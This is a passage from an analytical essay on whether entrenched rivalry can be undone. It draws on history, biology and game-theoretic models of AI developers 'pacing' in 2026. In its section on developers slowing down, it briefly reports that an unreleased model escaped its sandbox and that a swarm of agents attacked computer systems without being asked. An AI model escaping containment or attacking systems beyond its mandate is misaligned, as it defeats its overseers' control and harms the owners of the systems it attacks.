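Nunn and Wantchekon had partly allowed for this problem by adjusting their margins of error for similarities between places within five degrees of each other (about 550 kilometres at the equator). The margins barely changed, but the adjustment ignores similarities over longer distances. Their evidence that people keep their level of trust when they move is harder to explain as an accident of geography.

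Even if all the estimates are right, these studies compare places and don't measure whether hostility can fall overall. Suppose one town has 60 violent incidents a decade and another has 10. If both figures fell by 90%, the first town would still be six times as violent, so a study of persistence would find the same ratio. Williams's claim is about whether competition can decline everywhere, and it could decline a lot everywhere while differences between places last.

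### France and Germany

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. Their first serious attempt at reconciliation, the Locarno treaties of 1925, failed. Germany accepted its western border in the treaties, and the two countries' foreign ministers shared the 1926 Nobel Peace Prize, but Germany invaded France in 1940.

The attempt that succeeded began in May 1950, when Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which started work in 1952.

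Coal and steel were the main materials of armaments, so supervising them made secret rearmament harder. The European Coal and Steel Community's High Authority could demand information from firms and fine them for breaking the rules. A country planning an attack would have had less chance of surprising its neighbour, so a country that held back had less to fear. The treaty also restricted cartels and subsidies, so steelmakers kept competing for customers after their governments had stopped preparing for war with each other.

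Outsiders did much to make this possible. The Allies had defeated and occupied Germany. American aid was helping to rebuild Western Europe, American troops remained there, and the United States wanted West Germany to recover as a partner against the Soviet Union. None of those conditions had existed in the same form after the First World War. It is therefore a case of hysteresis, since ending the rivalry took defeat, occupation and a common enemy as well as a treaty.

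The case of France and West Germany is less encouraging because they cooperated partly as a result of sharing an enemy in a larger rivalry. If AGI dominated every country, there would be no outside army to impose peace and perhaps no outside enemy to give countries a reason to cooperate.

### The nuclear arms race

The nuclear arms race matches Williams's argument more closely, because he uses arms races as an example of competition that makes later disarmament unlikely. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose for four decades, to about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 it had fallen to about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a decline of more than 80%.

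Nobody had the power to force the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm. The Soviet economy was struggling, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors check. In 1991 they signed a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Later that year, without a treaty, each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and trusted the other to follow.

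The cuts in US and Russian nuclear warheads are strong evidence that rivals can reverse an arms race without a world government or a conqueror. But the rivalry eased less than the warhead numbers suggest, since both countries still rely on the threat to use the thousands of weapons that remain. Many of the warheads they gave up were surplus, so losing them did little to reduce their security. AI developers might find it much harder to give up the systems that bring in their revenue.

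The cooperation has also decayed. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. On-site inspections under New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, stopped in 2020 when the pandemic began. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest arsenals. SIPRI estimated that China, which neither treaty covered, had at least 600 warheads by January 2025, about 100 more than a year earlier.

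Neither the nuclear powers' arms race nor their restraint proved permanent. This is a problem for both halves of Williams's theory, since he expects a cooperative order to be as stable as a competitive one. Cooperation between the nuclear powers needed continuing inspection and political support, and it weakened when those disappeared.

### How rival cells became bodies

The longest record of competition giving way to cooperation comes from biology. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. Mitochondria, the structures inside our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

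Multicellular life, Williams's own example of what cooperation can achieve, evolved independently at least 25 times by a common estimate. No outside power arranged it, but it took so long that it gives little reason to expect a quick recovery from entrenched competition.

A small example shows how natural selection can favour cooperation. One group has 80 cooperators and 20 selfish members, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 selfish members. Everyone has one offspring, plus two more multiplied by the share of cooperators in the group, but each cooperator has 0.2 fewer because helping is costly. The next generation looks like this:

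| | Cooperators | Selfish members | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 192 | 52 | 79%, down from 80% |
| Mostly selfish group | 24 | 112 | 18%, down from 20% |
| Both groups together | 216 | 164 | 57%, up from 50% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the more cooperative group grows faster. The rise won't last if the groups stay separate, since selfish members will eventually take over each of them. But if a group could make its selfish members have 0.3 fewer offspring each, cooperators would also do better within the group, and cooperation would be secure.

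Animals and insect colonies limit internal competition in several ways. An animal's body usually grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells start with nearly identical genes and have little to gain from competing. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has a 50% chance of being passed on. In honeybee colonies, workers can lay eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat almost all of them, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

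These controls sometimes fail. Cancer cells multiply and harm the body, and one canine cancer has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years. Some mouse genes reach more than 90% of a male's offspring instead of the usual 50%. Cooperation can even disappear completely, as it did when some colony-forming bees evolved back to solitary life.

The transitions also moved competition to a higher level. The cells in a wolf cooperate, but wolves fight each other, and so do packs. Copied minds, which would start out nearly as alike as the cells of a body, could likewise cooperate within groups while the groups compete.

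Biology therefore suggests that Williams's proposals should aim more specifically to remove the advantage of cheating within a network and to limit competition between networks.

### People die, and software can be copied

Human rivalries often ended after new people took over. Three elderly Soviet leaders died in the two and a half years before Gorbachev came to power. AI systems need not age, and an organisation could keep copies of one with the same goals indefinitely. If new leaders or generations were important in ending past rivalries, a rivalry between AI systems could last much longer.

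Copying could also make a rivalry easier to end. Nobody could bring back the statesmen of 1925 after their policy had failed, but a developer could restore an earlier, more cooperative model or change every copy of a hostile one. Whether that happened would depend on who controlled the copies. Even without exact copying, Jedlička expects early choices about training data and rules to leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. He uses historical analogies only to suggest patterns and doesn't expect AI to repeat any particular one.

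The historical record is also too short to show that any rivalry will last forever. Even if a rivalry had continued through all 5,000 years of recorded history, its chance of ending could still be as high as 6% per century, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, rivalries would last less than 2,000 years on average.

The sample is biased too. Economists discuss QWERTY because it survived, and historians of peace study France and Germany because they reconciled. Rivalries that ended when one side destroyed the other, as Rome destroyed Carthage, usually appear in histories of conquest. Nobody would have survived to record a nuclear war that killed everyone. The peaceful endings show that entrenched rivalries can be undone, but counting them would overstate how likely that is.

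## Whether rival AI developers can slow down together

The race among AI developers in 2026 avoids the bias in those historical examples because nobody chose it for its outcome. It involves the conduct of firms and states rather than AI systems, so it can't show how an AGI would treat its rivals. It is still relevant because Williams expects firms and governments to build the first AGI, and they would have to hold back together to follow his advice to delay it. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers endorsed "pacing", or holding development back so that safety work can keep up. Two developers slowed part of their own work, but not under any agreement.

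### Racing ahead of safety

In an early model of AI races, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), several teams each decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Disaster can become more likely as more teams join and, more surprisingly, as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

Real developers can also speed up or slow down in response to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms, each of which can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety work raises the safety threshold at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further past it. A disaster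 permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β (beta). Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. For two firms level with the safety threshold, pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does. Which of these can last depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

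| Risk of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pace. If the risk is below this, the firms prefer a race even to a pacing agreement that everyone would keep. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gives up by pacing alone. If the risk is above this, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

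In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the risk so that a race is as dangerous as it would be with a constant risk of 0.9, which means about a 59% chance of disaster per unit of time (the units are arbitrary). That is in the middle range. The leading firm is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the rival will catch up, and the result depends on what the rival does next. These are the leader's expected profits, as multiples of its current rate of profit:

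| | Rival paces after catching up | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Leader slows down | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| Leader races | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Fudenberg and Koh give the figures for racing and for slowing down alone, and the 0.370 follows from their formulas. The game is a stag hunt in which racing corresponds to hunting hare. The possible gain from slowing down is almost five times the possible loss, so a leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same.

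For firms that start level with the safety threshold, history and expectations can decide the outcome only in this middle range. At a risk of 0.4, both firms would race even if they trusted each other completely. At 1.2, both would slow down even after a history of mutual suspicion, because each would gain by slowing down whatever the other did.

Faster safety work can also lower the cutoffs. If the risk were a constant 0.9 for any firm past the threshold, raising the speed of safety work from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be stable. More patient firms also pace more readily if the risk grows as the race goes on. But when the risk starts at zero and climbs steadily with distance, racing may remain stable even if safety work is very fast.

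The model also contains something like Williams's point of no return. Firms that are already ahead of safety have to stop and wait for it, losing growth and remaining in danger while they do. With a constant risk of 0.9, waiting together is worthwhile only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Two firms that started level with safety would pass that point after racing for 0.12 units, and would then do better to keep racing than to wait together. Even so, a disaster would end the race after about 1.1 units on average. The model also leaves out any government that could step in.

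Suppose racing instead of pacing would add 20 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth. The lower cutoff would then be about 18%, meaning that pacing could last only if racing carried at least that much risk of disaster each year. The cutoff is so high because the firms would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace. Nobody has measured which range real developers are in. Real developers also disagree about the size of the risk, whereas the two firms in the model agree.

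### What rivals can't see

Developers often have stronger AI systems than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead, which it keeps even if the rival finds out and starts racing too.

With a constant risk of 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the two firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Beyond the limit, each firm gains by cheating on a partner that paces, although both would be better off if neither cheated, so secrecy has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

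Knowledge of rivals therefore helps in this model, but it can do harm in the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where teams choose only once and can't respond to a breach they learn about later. Developers train new AI systems repeatedly and can change their plans, so the newer model is the better guide here.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, which tests advanced AI models, follow their internal research. This would shorten the lag and help rivals slow down together only if the rivals learned at least the outline of what the evaluators saw.

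When the risk is in the middle range, the threat that the first breach will trigger a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Real firms might prefer to forgive a breach and resume pacing, which would make cheating more tempting but less disastrous.

### From a statement to a delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main point was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (Reece, 2026). According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The statement asked for the ability to slow down without asking anyone to do so.

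OpenAI was the first developer to slow down. In August it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. This fits the theory, in which firms are more willing to slow down when they think the risk is higher. It also suggests that a developer may wait for an accident before revising its estimate of the risk.

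In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow AI development for two main reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

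The essay proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

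Rival leaders quickly responded with support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, among the supporters.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left the companies to police themselves, and Basu reports no limit on how fast they develop AI. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

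Agreeing on details was harder. Altman told OpenAI's staff about three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every leading developer to agree on a method.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because, he said, leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

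*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law for the whole industry that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days and lets the government block models that are too dangerous.

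### How much time six weeks buys

A six-week delay to one training run doesn't delay AI progress by six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the effect at a median of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, and considers this a slight underestimate. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has estimated the effects of several measures:

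| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

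The estimates for the waits assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The last measure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then shift most of it from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety work. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research.

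*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures aren't independent evidence, since they depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development.

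Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On these estimates, nothing Anthropic has adopted would add close to that much time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop, but had read the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure.

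Development had meanwhile sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A company working at double speed could stop for half of every year and still match its old average. METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Better tools would speed up research even at a company with no rivals, so the acceleration doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere. But at the faster pace, the same delay gives up more progress, and catching up afterwards takes less time.

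### Whether anyone has followed

In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether any other company would do the same. As of 5 December 2026, no rival appears to have announced a matching delay, and no government has required one.

Altman replied within hours of Amodei's announcement. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people's abilities, and said these limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. But OpenAI also considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These positions are compatible if the limits lie well above today's models, but they don't amount to a promise to slow down now.

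Five days of silence are weak evidence about whether rivals will slow down together, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model even several weeks of silence might be. When one firm leads in the model, its rival keeps racing until it catches up, whether or not the two slow down together afterwards. If Anthropic is in the lead, as many observers think, the other developers would be expected to use the six weeks to close the gap in either case. The two cases differ only once the developers are level.

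OpenAI paused in August, more than three months before Anthropic's delay, so Anthropic could be the one that followed. But there is no sign that either company slowed on condition that the other did. Two companies can each pause for their own reasons without trusting each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such pauses would be better evidence of high perceived risk than of cooperation.

The most useful change so far may be the use of outside evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the accord recommends them for the other signatories. If they reveal breaches sooner, more ambitious agreements become possible, which would be a gain even if the six-week delay achieved nothing by itself.

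### Protection for the leaders

Some critics think pacing would mainly benefit the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this view to the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established firms.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell its shares to the public. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion and that trading began 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is sincere but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

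The theory gives this objection some support. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under certain conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. They would be cooperating at the expense of everyone exposed to the risk. An agreement among developers could also raise prices or keep newcomers out. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing agents similarly cooperated against their customers.

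Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its details. A limit on the most capable models would restrain Anthropic and OpenAI before it affected a small company. Mandatory audits and evaluators would be harder for a small company to afford, though every company would have to pay for them. So a law could address much of the criticism by applying the expensive duties only to frontier developers and having someone other than the developers enforce them. Amodei's plan involves the government, so it is more than self-regulation, but the parts now in force are voluntary.

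Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes safety practices attractive and others copy them. He says this works best for the company in the lead and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and the other towards superintelligence. The practices would have to improve enough to outweigh the extra speed, and Mowshowitz thinks they are still far from adequate.

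### Rivals who press ahead

The older objection to slowing down is that somebody else won't. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the middle range of the model, expecting a race can help cause one, so an influential person who announces that pacing is hopeless makes it a little less likely to work. In the lowest range, the objection holds whatever people expect, because the rival would race anyway.

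A US law could make American developers slow down together by fining any company that broke the limit, as a singleton would, but it couldn't bind China. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if a cap on computing power delayed US developers by a year, it could erase that lead unless China slowed down too. He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and would keep restricting exports to China to protect the lead.

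Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead, arguing that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slowdown, and a lead of a few months is too short for that. If China proved determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing.

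Both positions depend on how China would respond, which neither Amodei nor Lifland can know. China's response may depend on what the United States does first, since neither country has much reason to hold back if it sees the other's developers racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to firms. If so, secrecy would be a bigger problem between states than between firms, because neither state is likely to give the other's inspectors the access an employee has. A treaty enforced by AGIs might one day solve this, but that isn't possible yet. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises. It lets the two governments exchange warnings but doesn't commit either to slow down.

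### What would count as entrenchment

A failure to slow down in 2027 would show that competition was strong, but not that it had become harder to escape. For that, one would have to see the same kind of effort achieve less and less, or see rivals go on racing after the reasons they gave for it had gone. The most informative events would be these:

| Event to watch | Competition is becoming entrenched if | It remains reversible if |
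|---|---|---|
| Rivals draw level with a developer that slowed down | They keep racing, and the developer abandons pacing | They slow down as well |
| Auditors publish how developers use their computing power | The share for capabilities research stays high despite promises to cut it | The share falls and stays down |
| Somebody breaks a pacing agreement | The agreement collapses and nobody can restore it | The others penalise the breach and the agreement survives |
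| A government limits the speed of development | Developers evade the limit or get it repealed | The limit restrains the leaders for years |
| Developers consider another delay | It takes a worse accident or a larger subsidy than the last one did | The same pressure, or less, is enough |

Announcements are weak evidence either way about whether rival developers can slow down together, because a chief executive can endorse a slowdown while giving up almost nothing. A delay is better evidence if the developer gives up a lot by delaying and outsiders can check that it did. The best evidence would be a developer slowing down while it had a real chance of overtaking the leader.

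Bostrom and Assadi expect competition to persist whichever system comes first, so even clear entrenchment would not by itself favour Williams over them. Williams's claim implies that developers could still agree to slow down before AGI arrives, but that the same efforts would fail afterwards. Researchers still dispute whether AGI has arrived, so nobody can say whether the events of 2026 came before or after it. A lasting pacing agreement would count directly against Williams's claim if AGI has already arrived. If it hasn't, the agreement would show only that rivals can cooperate before AGI, which Williams already accepts.
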